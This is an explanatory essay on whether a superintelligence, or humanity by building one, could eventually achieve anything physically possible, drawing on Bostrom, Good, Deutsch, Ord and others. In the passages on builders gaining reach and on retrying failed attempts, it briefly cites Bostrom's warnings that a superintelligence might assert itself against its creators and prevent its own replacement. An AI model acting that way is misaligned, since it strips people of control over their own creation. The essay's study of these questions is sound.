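# Indirect reach: could a superintelligence achieve anything, and could we achieve it by building one?

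## What does "indirect reach" mean?

People cannot fly with their bodies alone, but they can build aircraft that carry them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same distinction to thinking. An intelligence's direct reach is what it can achieve with its current abilities. Its indirect reach is what it can eventually achieve, including by first creating something more capable than itself. If people can one day build a machine that thinks far better than they do, then whatever that machine could achieve is, in one sense, already within their reach.

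Aircraft are only a partial model of indirect reach, because they extend what their builders can do but leave all the inventing to the builders. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, the AI researcher Demis Hassabis calls it incredible that minds suited to hunting and gathering went on to build telescopes, jets and computers. A machine that thinks better than people would take over the next round of inventing, and might invent an even better machine.

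### Superintelligence and its three forms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of thought. Bostrom's definition is a little looser, requiring only that an intellect far outperform today's best human minds in "many very general cognitive domains", and he admits that this is still quite vague (p. 52). A calculator or chess program does not qualify, however far it outperforms people, because it does only one task. Bostrom also specifies that the comparison is with humans of the early twenty-first century (p. 55). World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended some 12,000 years ago, and he thinks that growth alone could make present-day humanity count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

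Some later authors compare a superintelligence with groups instead of individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes a superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. This higher standard makes some difference to the argument about reach, because organisations build such machines. A system that only beats the best individual might still be a weaker researcher than the laboratory that made it.

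Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software (p. 53). Running ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

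A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our communications technology and a million times our population (p. 56). If one person in every 10 billion is a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

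A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter" (p. 56). Nobody has experience of minds much better than the best human ones, so Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, but these animals lack complex language and can barely plan ahead. A quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees (p. 57).

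*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The notes also cast some doubt on whether the collective form is separate, since adding people seems to be a way of becoming faster or better. In the discussion below the notes, a reader called PhilGoetz disputes the MegaEarth example. Using four lists of significant advances, PhilGoetz found that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, the number of geniuses is a poor measure of what MegaEarth could do. Bostrom's example still works if MegaEarth could do vastly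 more than we can, even if that is far less than a million times as much.

### From direct to indirect reach

The three forms differ in direct reach, and Bostrom doubts that they can be definitively ranked (p. 58). The order depends largely on how fast the fast system is and how clever the clever one is. Other things being equal, speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective does best where the work splits into parts or needs many perspectives. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one.

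Quality, "in some vague sense", may matter most. A solitary genius can write *In Search of Lost Time*, and Bostrom asks whether an office building full of literary hacks could produce its equal. He suspects that some problems in strategy and science, and perhaps the old problems of philosophy, similarly have parts that depend on one another so heavily that nobody can solve them piecemeal.

His argument about indirect reach takes two sentences. Any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the others; therefore their indirect reaches are equal. The step he leaves unstated is that whatever a system's creations can achieve counts towards the system's own indirect reach. MegaEarth might face a problem that only a quality superintelligence can solve. It could then set its 700,000 geniuses to building one, and Bostrom allows for exactly this when he writes that a loose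 collective could not solve such a problem "other than by first amplifying its own intelligence". A quality superintelligence, for its part, could build fast emulations or a huge population of cooperating minds. (The theory of computation supplies a more formal argument for a related equality.)

Bostrom then includes humanity in the class, supposing that people can eventually create some form of superintelligence. One form is enough, since it could produce the other two. But he adds that the three forms are much closer to one another than humanity is to any of them, because each could create the others sooner than people, starting from today, could create even one. Two systems can therefore have the same indirect reach but need very different amounts of time to use it.

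Bostrom gives the plainest illustration in an endnote to a later chapter (p. 279). Settling other galaxies is far beyond today's technology, so it lies outside humanity's direct reach. But people could in principle use the capabilities they have to develop the ones they lack, which puts it within their indirect reach. Bostrom adds that the civilisation would have to act as one, think very long-term, avoid destroying itself, face no intelligent opposition and start above a certain threshold of capability. He makes a similar reservation when he restates the equality of reach on p. 99. In a world without competing agents, he writes, the absolute capability of a superintelligence above some minimum "does not matter much", since a system that starts with enough can plan how to acquire the rest.

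### Earlier and more popular versions

The idea that a capable enough builder can build something better than itself is older than Bostrom's book. The mathematician John von Neumann had much of it by 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects passages in which he describes a critical level of complexity for automata, or self-operating machines. An automaton below that level can produce only simpler automata, while one above it can produce others "of higher potentialities than itself", and the process can become explosive.

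The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected that medicine would then advance greatly every month, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978. An editor of the volume added in square brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

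The version that people still quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom includes this condition when quoting the sentence (p. 4). The condition is odd because Good expects the machine to explain how to control it, so the machine has to be docile before anyone knows how to keep it that way.

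Good was ambivalent about building an ultraintelligent machine. The essay opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of one. A little later, Good tries to estimate its value. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good reasons that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine could either give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant.

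Hassabis gave the idea its best-known commercial form. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, he recalled pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a two-step business plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." By solving intelligence he meant building artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. "Everything else" originally meant all the big questions in science, though he now includes productivity and much else. He explains that there were too many such questions for one lifetime, so he chose to reach them indirectly, by building a tool to help with all of them.

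DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a small working example of indirect reach. Structural biologists had determined about 150,000 protein structures over some fifty years. AlphaFold predicted about 200 million in roughly a year, as Hassabis and Manyika recount. It is a narrow tool that learned from those 150,000 structures, so it is more like an aircraft than like Good's machine. Still, by first building this tool, its makers got a result that they could never have got by hand.

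### Three claims that people run together

Arguments of this kind tend to mix three claims:

1. All sufficiently capable intelligences have the same indirect reach.
2. That reach covers everything that is physically possible.
3. Whoever builds the system gains its reach.

None of these claims follows from the others. Two systems could have equal reach and both fall short of much that physics allows. A machine could be able to do anything physically possible while its builders got nothing they wanted. Yet the claims are easily merged in one sentence. In a June 2025 essay, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), the head of OpenAI writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". "Anything else" concerns how far the reach extends, and "we" concerns who benefits. The step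 from the first to the second depends entirely on "good governance", which Altman puts in brackets.

Bostrom asserts that sufficiently capable intelligences have the same indirect reach, provided they have time, a sufficient starting point and no serious opponents. He includes humanity among them only if it can eventually build a superintelligence.

He comes fairly close to claiming that this reach covers everything physically possible, but he does not go that far. He thinks a superintelligence that faced no intelligent opposition and already had a device for building things molecule by molecule could acquire the "complete inventory" of technologies useful to its goals (p. 100). Having every useful technology is less than being able to bring about every possible outcome. He also treats the speed of light as a limit on how much of the universe any civilisation could settle, though he concedes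 that a superintelligent civilisation might extend its reach in some way we now think impossible (p. 278). Genewein and colleagues explicitly reject the stronger claim that a superintelligence could achieve "anything". They write that even progress far beyond human level would not make a system "omnipotent" or guarantee a cure for ageing or a restored climate.

Bostrom warns against the claim that the builders gain the system's reach. He places humanity in the same class as a superintelligence because of what people could bring into being, which leaves open whether the results would suit them. On his account, a superintelligence is a great source of power for a project only if the project can control it. "The more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself", he writes (p. 95), and the system might successfully assert itself against the project that created it, as well as against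 the rest of the world.

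## Why would different intelligences end up with the same reach?

Bostrom's argument for equal indirect reach depends on a single relation between systems, the ability of one to create another. The logic is sound, but it relies on guesses about technology.

### The argument as a chain of creation

Let D(x) be everything that a system x can do directly, with the abilities it has now, and let x → y mean that x can create y. A chain of creation starts at x and follows these arrows for zero or more steps. For example, x might create y, which then creates z. The indirect reach of x, or R(x), is everything that at least one system in a chain from x can do directly. R(x) always includes D(x), because x itself is part of every chain.

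Suppose that x can create y. Adding x to the front of any chain that starts at y gives a chain that starts at x, so R(x) includes everything in R(y). If y can also create x, the same reasoning shows that R(y) includes everything in R(x). Each set then includes the other, so R(x) = R(y). The proof also works if the two systems can create each other only through intermediaries.

As an example, take humanity and two imaginary machines. Swift is very fast, and Deep has a better quality of mind.

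| System | Can do directly | Can create | Indirect reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Design bridges | Swift | Bridges, drugs, physics |
| Swift | Design bridges, screen a billion drugs | Deep | Bridges, drugs, physics |
| Deep | Design bridges, invent a new physics | Swift | Bridges, drugs, physics |

Swift and Deep can create each other, so their reaches must be equal. Humanity can create Swift, which can create Deep, so humanity's reach is at least as large as theirs. It is also no larger, even though neither machine creates people in this example, because the machines can already do everything that people can do directly. If only people could do something, and the machines could not create people, humanity's reach would be larger.

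If we delete the arrow from humanity to Swift, humanity's reach shrinks to designing bridges, while the machines still have equal reach. Humanity's place in the group therefore depends entirely on Bostrom's supposition that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

The systems in a chain do not have to be single minds. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services that perform various tasks, including developing new services. Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities in general, which makes it a matter of indirect reach. Such a collection could lack a skill today and still have it within reach, because it could develop a service with that skill.

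### Chance, time and DeepMind's definition

The proof treats "can create" as all or nothing, but real projects sometimes fail. If each step in a chain succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, a chain of five steps succeeds about 59% of the time and a chain of twenty only 12%. So the proof no longer works if "can" means "would succeed at least nine times in ten". Even if x can create y and y can create z in this sense, x might get to z by this route only 81% of the time.

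Trying again helps a lot. With two independent attempts per step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the five-step chain succeeds 95% of the time. But this only works if the builders can try again after a failure, and Bostrom thinks they may not be able to when building a superintelligence. "It also looks like we will only get one chance", he writes in his preface (p. vii), because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it.

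Another meaning of "can" allows for small errors better. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch defines a constructor as anything that can cause a physical transformation and keep its ability to cause it again. Catalysts are constructors, and factories are approximately constructors, since they make mistakes and wear out. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well the performer could keep its ability. On this definition, a success rate of 59% does not rule out a task being possible, provided that better methods could bring the rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

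Deutsch then proposes a "composition principle": any network of possible tasks is itself a possible task, so long as the outputs of each task are suitable inputs for the next. This conjectured law of physics is closely related to the step of joining chains together. The condition on inputs is easy to overlook, but if building Swift used up the energy or materials that Swift would need to build Deep, the chain would stop there, even though each step was possible separately.

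Combining tasks can also make more things possible. Two tasks may each be impossible because they break a conservation law, yet be possible together because they break it by equal and opposite amounts. Deutsch's point implies that a list of what each system can do by itself may leave out some of what several systems could do together.

Time limits are a more serious problem for equal reach. Suppose humanity needs fifty years to build Swift, while each machine needs one year to build the other. With a limit of ten years, both machines can reach everything in the table and humanity can only design bridges. With a limit of sixty years, the three are equal again. Many results that people care about have deadlines. If a patient has five years to live, humanity cannot save that patient through a chain that takes fifty-one years to produce the right drug. Equal reach therefore holds only for results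 that even the slowest system in the group can achieve in time.

Genewein and colleagues use limits of this kind to exclude indirect reach from their definition of superintelligence. They define levels of machine intelligence by comparison with human performance, and they note that people become more capable as their technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task. This is Bostrom's argument about humanity's indirect reach, but Genewein and colleagues treat it as a loophole, because if they allowed it, no machine could ever count as better than people.

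Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and culture available in 2010. It must also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more, so it would have about a year to do what takes the experts ten. They note that, under these limits, the experts could not build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

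That last point is a judgement about how hard superintelligence is to build. If tens of thousands of experts could have built one in a few years with the technology of 2010, the loophole would reopen. The judgement seems safe, since AI researchers worldwide did not manage it between 2010 and 2020, even with computers that improved every year. The definition also shows that a precise claim about direct reach has to hold fixed the number of people, their tools and their time. Indirect reach is what people can achieve when all three are free to grow.

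Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no such limits. A system would count as a superintelligence if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Building another superintelligence would then not be a loophole, because the system could do that alone too. They reject this "human obsolescence" definition partly because people working with AI might keep adding something far into the superintelligent range, which would set the bar much higher. They also think it encourages the mistaken idea that people would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile.

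### Does early life have the same reach?

The argument may prove too much. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) dates the oldest undisputed fossils to about 3.5 billion years ago. Complex cells took some 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and many-celled organisms another 1.4 billion. People came at the end of this chain and may create a superintelligence. If every chain of causes counts, then the first microbes had the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, and so did the cloud of gas from which the solar system formed. Nobody would say that a gas cloud "can" cure diseases, so the definition of reach needs a further condition.

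One possible condition is intention, since microbes never intended to produce people. But requiring a system to intend each particular result would exclude too much. Bostrom suggests that people may be unable even to conceive of some problems that a superintelligence could solve (p. 272), and they cannot intend to solve a problem they cannot conceive of. The requirement would therefore put outside humanity's reach the results for which a superintelligence would be most useful.

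A looser condition is more promising: a result is within a system's reach if the system could deliberately take the first step towards it, as a way of gaining abilities it lacks. Humanity meets this condition, but microbes and gas clouds don't. People can set out to build a better researcher without knowing what it will discover, just as a patient can ask for a cure without knowing what it will be. In Drexler's model, concrete human goals guide the development of new services, so people could keep steering the chain after its first step.

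Reliability is another candidate. Deutsch defines a constructor as capable of a task only if it produces the right result whenever it gets suitable materials. There is little reason to think that microbes would lead to people every time, so this requirement would exclude early life without mentioning intention. But it might also exclude humanity. Bostrom allows that a rerun of human history might have had only slow invention and no Industrial Revolution. If even the Industrial Revolution depended on luck, people can hardly be a reliable means of producing superintelligence.

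The looser condition about intention fits Bostrom's use of the term best, since he bases humanity's indirect reach on a superintelligence that people could set out to build. But the condition covers only what the first system intends. Later systems in the chain may have different aims, and a chain that people started on purpose could still end in something nobody wanted.

### From equal reach to universal reach

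Two systems can have equal reach even if neither can do much. Two calculators that could only do arithmetic and build each other would have equal reach. Showing that any sufficiently capable system could eventually do whatever physics permits requires a further argument for universality.

The best-established universality result is about computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can compute. The thesis is not a theorem, because "step-by-step method" has no exact definition, but nobody has found a counterexample.

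Bostrom points out in an endnote that, by this standard, all three forms of superintelligence are equivalent to each other and to an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper (p. 271). He thinks a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out a Turing machine's steps by hand, and that even a gifted and docile chimpanzee might. But such a person presumably could not develop general relativity independently. Bostrom therefore sets this equivalence aside and asks what systems can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time.

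Turing's result is also limited to calculation. A person who carries out the steps of an aircraft-design program produces a design but doesn't build the aircraft. The result also doesn't show that a computer could simulate every physical process. Genewein and colleagues call that a widely accepted conjecture and note that the physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could reproduce.

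John von Neumann extended Turing's idea from calculating to building. *Origins of Life* (2017) explains that a universal constructor could build any object in a given class if it had enough resources. The class can be narrow, so a machine that could build everything made of toy bricks would be a universal constructor for brick objects. Whether a true universal constructor could exist, even in principle, is an open problem.

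A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, builds whichever protein its RNA instructions specify, so Deutsch classes it (together with its helper molecules) as a programmable constructor. But it makes only proteins, while a technological civilisation has a much wider range. *Origins of Life* cites launching satellites and producing technetium, an element that hardly occurs in nature, and treats such a civilisation as a better approximation to a universal constructor.

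The most important question for humanity is whether a non-universal system can build a universal one. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) defines a universal constructor as a device that, given only a program, could bring about any transformation that any other device could under the same circumstances. According to the paper, non-universal constructors should be able to build one, even if the laws of physics contain no ready-made designs for such devices. The paper says that a proof of this should exist but does not give one, so the most important step in the argument is still a conjecture.

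Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, makes the stronger claim that any transformation of physical objects, in a given time and with given resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge" (ch. 3). He argues by contradiction. If no law forbade a transformation, but technology could never achieve it with any knowledge, that permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch says that every regularity has an explanation, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. So a law would forbid the transformation after all.

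The argument assumes that every regularity has an explanation, which is a philosophical commitment that no one has proved. A larger gap is that "given the right knowledge" leaves open whether anyone could find that knowledge. The instructions for some machine might fit on a few pages and still be so unlike anything already known that no search would ever find them. Deutsch needs a further claim to rule this out. In Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he says that only the laws of physics put insurmountable obstacles in the way of creating knowledge. The growth of science since the seventeenth century gives this claim some support, but a few centuries of success cannot show that there is no limit further on.

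From his claim about knowledge, Deutsch concludes that people are already universal constructors, and that "all entities with universal reach necessarily have the same reach" (ch. 3). Their reach is equal because each can reach everything, so his argument does not need systems that create one another. He supports it with cases of people getting around the limits of their bodies. Primates cannot make their own vitamin C and die without it, but human farms and factories produce more than a tonne of it in Oxfordshire every week. If progress ever required two thumbs on each hand, people could build robots or gloves that had them. In his view, an environment must supply only matter, energy and evidence.

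Bostrom's counterpart to this is the technological completion conjecture, first published in *The Future of Humanity*. He proposes that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained. He reasons that progress in one field tends to make other fields easier. Better instruments and general understanding might make a technology that everyone had neglected so simple to develop that even a tiny effort would be enough.

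In *Superintelligence* (p. 299), Bostrom compares all the capabilities that technology could provide to a large box, and research effort to sand that people pour into it. Where they pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, they eventually fill the whole box. If he is right, two civilisations that both continue their research will end up with the same basic capabilities, even if they develop them in a different order. This route to equal reach does not require either civilisation to be able to create the other.

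Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physics but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. The second possibility is less of a problem for claims about reach, since a capability that people could develop but never do is still within their reach. The conjecture also depends on an important condition, that research doesn't stop before all the obtainable capabilities have been developed. Bostrom thinks this condition is especially relevant where there is a risk of existential catastrophe (p. 230).

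### Are some problems beyond any number of people?

Bostrom and Deutsch both think that humanity's reach may be enormous, but they disagree about whether people would have to create a better kind of mind to use it. Bostrom thinks there are problems that no group of ordinary people, however large, could solve piecemeal. These problems would also have no intermediate steps that people could check separately (p. 58). A large group makes progress by dividing up the work and checking the pieces, so it would lose its main advantage on such problems and would have to amplify its own intelligence before it could solve them.

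Bostrom's evidence comes partly from gaps in human ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes, though they perform normally in other ways. He infers that some talents require specialised brain circuits as well as general processing power, and that there may be valuable talents that no human has (p. 57). He speculates that philosophy progresses so slowly because the human brain is unsuited to it, and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs (p. 59).

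Deutsch rejects this line of thought (ch. 3) in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If people lack only speed and memory, Deutsch argues, computers can provide them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no automation could make up for, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people can understand anything that anyone can understand.

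This reply is weakest where it moves from "people cannot understand it" to "it has no explanation". Human working memory holds about four or five ideas at once (p. 60 of *Superintelligence*), and an explanation might exist that would be clear to a mind that could hold hundreds of related ideas. Deutsch would presumably answer that this is only a shortage of memory, but extra memory outside the head may not work like memory inside it. A person who carried out the steps of a superintelligent program on paper would produce its answers but might not understand any of them.

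Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate finding an answer from understanding it. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People can study a proof like this line by line even if they would never have found it. Deutsch could therefore be right that people can understand any explanation, even if Bostrom is right that they would never discover some of them unaided. But mathematical proofs are an unusually favourable case because their steps can be checked one at a time, and Bostrom describes the hardest problems as those that lack such steps.

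## What could no intelligence achieve?

Deutsch thinks that people can achieve whatever the laws of nature allow, but even he accepts that those laws forbid a great deal. If they prevent every possible system from achieving a result, that result is also beyond indirect reach, because a chain of creation can achieve a result only if some system in the chain can bring it about directly.

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. Five are physical law, arrangements of matter that cannot exist, facts that nobody can observe, calculations that take too long, and questions that no method can settle. The sixth is that experiments on living bodies or economies run at their own pace, which mostly affects how long a chain takes.

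### Physical law

Nothing travels faster than light, which limits communication within a large mind as well as travel. A signal at light speed takes about an eighth of a second to go round the Earth but some 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A mind spread across the galaxy could hold a huge amount of knowledge, but its distant parts could hardly work together on anything urgent.

Three other laws limit computation itself. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could therefore erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. The principle applies only to erasing, so a "reversible" computer that never discarded information could in theory do more with the same energy.

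Under Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a figure found by dividing its energy, mc², by Planck's constant. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can store, given its energy and size. A sphere of one-metre radius containing one kilogram of matter can hold at most about 2.6×10⁴³ bits. Both limits are so far above what any existing computer can do that they rule out very little that people currently want.

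Limits on arrangements of matter are more varied. Nobody could build a solid gold ball as wide as the Earth's orbit, because it would collapse into a black hole. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a less obvious example in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He calculates that in the distant future, anything that drifts more than 17.3 billion light years away can never come back, because the space in between will be growing too fast. Some proposals for keeping life going forever need structures that grow without limit, which this boundary would seem to prevent.

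Genewein and colleagues concede that their list seldom settles whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or bringing back lost biodiversity. In the case of ageing, no known law forbids repairing an old body, and every baby grows from cells that its ageing parents produced. But whether anyone could repair a whole person without damaging their memories depends on biology, which Landauer's and Bremermann's limits do not cover. Restoring biodiversity may be harder in one respect, because even a perfect engineer would not know what to build if a species died out and no trace of its genome survives.

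### How much of the universe is within reach?

The speed of light sets one outer boundary that we can quantify. The expansion of space is accelerating, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

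Spacecraft would reach less than light does. In Ord's model, a craft that keeps up half the speed of light gets half as far, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only an eighth as many stars. Bostrom's own estimates (pp. 101–102) are lower:

| Top speed | Reachable stars, Bostrom | Reachable stars, from Ord's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 6×10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ to 10²² |
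| 99% of light speed | 2×10²⁰ | 10²¹ to 10²³ |

Bostrom's figures are at most a fifth of Ord's at the higher speed and at most a twentieth at half light speed. Part of the gap probably arises because Ord assumes that a craft stops along the way and accelerates again. A craft that only coasts loses speed as space expands, which can cut its range by up to half, and the effect is larger for slower craft. Bostrom's figures look like sensible estimates for a civilisation that launches its probes once, while Ord's look like an upper limit.

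The boundary is also slowly closing in. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach forever. That is only one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, so Ord reasons that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by the same fraction. A million years of delay would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would be left. If two civilisations have the same indirect reach but one takes a million years longer to use it, the slower one loses almost nothing by this measure.

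All these distances depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. Current measurements fit that model, but nobody knows the nature of dark energy, which causes the acceleration. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the boundary at 16.5 billion light years might not exist.

Bostrom also estimates how much computing a civilisation could do with these stars. Collectors around a star like the Sun could capture about 10²⁶ watts. Computers running close to Landauer's limit could use that power to perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Multiplying by 10²⁰ stars, and by the 10¹⁸ seconds for which a typical star shines, gives 10⁸⁵ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the online reading group, equates this to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

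This figure is a minimum, so it cannot serve as an upper limit. Ord describes two ways to exceed it. One is to drop matter into black holes, which can release 5.7% of its mass as light, whereas stars convert less than 0.1% of theirs. The other is to wait, because erasing a bit takes less energy when the surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of what it is today, so the same energy could power a trillion times as much computing. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned this strategy and that there may be no hardware that works reliably in such cold.

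Ord's figures also allow a rough upper estimate. The affectable universe contains about 10⁷⁰ joules of energy in all forms, and the temperature will stop falling at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes about 10⁻⁵³ joules, so all that energy would be enough for about 10¹²³ erasures. Most of the energy is dark energy, which perhaps nobody can use, so a realistic total would be far smaller unless reversible computing turns out to be practical on a large scale.

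### Missing information

Some information is out of reach however much computing power a system has. Suppose someone encrypts a letter with a random key as long as the letter, uses the key only once, and then destroys every copy. Every possible letter of that length now fits the encrypted text equally well. A superintelligence could guess from other evidence what the letter was about, but no amount of calculation on the encrypted text would help.

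Distance also limits what we can observe. Ord considers galaxies about 31 billion light years away, which is half as far as light can ever travel. Even if we watched one forever, we would see only the first 4.1 billion years of its history, because light from later events will never reach us.

There is also a limit on how much any system can learn from the evidence it does have. Genewein and colleagues explain this limit using AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it observes. On a weighted average over these hypotheses, no other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes. AIXI still makes mistakes, especially early on, when it has seen little. It also cannot be built, because no computer could carry out the calculation. Any real superintelligence would need at least as much evidence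 as AIXI, on average, to predict equally well.

### Can anyone predict a game of pinball?

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow so quickly that they soon dominate the outcome. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how severely this limits an arbitrarily intelligent player. He simplifies the game to a ball that bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and neighbouring disks are a distance L = 5 cm apart.

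If two balls head for the same disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit it at slightly different angles because the disk is curved. For nearly head-on hits, the angles differ by about d/R, where R is the disk's radius, and for glancing hits they differ by more. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it came in, which doubles the difference, so the paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. Here L is 5 centimetres and R is 2 centimetres, so 2L/R is 5 and the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

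Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty in the ball's position by 5¹², or about 244 million. If the player starts out knowing the position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, the uncertainty grows to about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Better instruments help only a little. Someone who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine bounces.

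Heninger argues that twelve bounces is a limit in principle, since quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This seems too strict for a ball this heavy. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anything can have both a position and a speed, but the limit is looser for heavier things. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an uncertainty of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk, which would take some 22 bounces to grow to the size of a disk. Heat and tiny flaws in the metal would presumably make the ball's path unpredictable much sooner. But even if 22 is the right number, Heninger's main point still holds, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

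Good pinball players still win consistently. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that reliably return it, so it spends little time among the disks. A more ambitious player could control the chaos. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a line that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Instability helps a controller because a small push has a large effect.

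Suppose a camera measures the ball to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce, and a magnet then corrects its path. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and then the camera and magnet repeat the process. The ball could stay among the disks all day. The limit of twelve bounces therefore applies only to a player who has to plan every bounce in advance.

This reply works only if the controller can measure and push faster than the errors grow, and in enough places. That is easy with one ball, but steering a storm might mean measuring and pushing air over thousands of kilometres. To choose the right push, the controller also still has to predict as far ahead as the push takes to work. Control is harder still if other agents are pushing too.

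Control is also useless for finding out what would happen without it. If a superintelligence steered a hurricane away from a city, it might never know whether the hurricane would have missed the city anyway. No one can control the past, either. And a pinball player who avoids the chaotic part of the table gives up whatever points it offers. That may be worthwhile in pinball, but avoiding chaos would be a poor choice for someone who needed a forecast of next year's weather.

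### Questions that no method can settle

Some limits would hold even for a computer with unlimited time and memory. The best-known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no method gives the right answer for every program.

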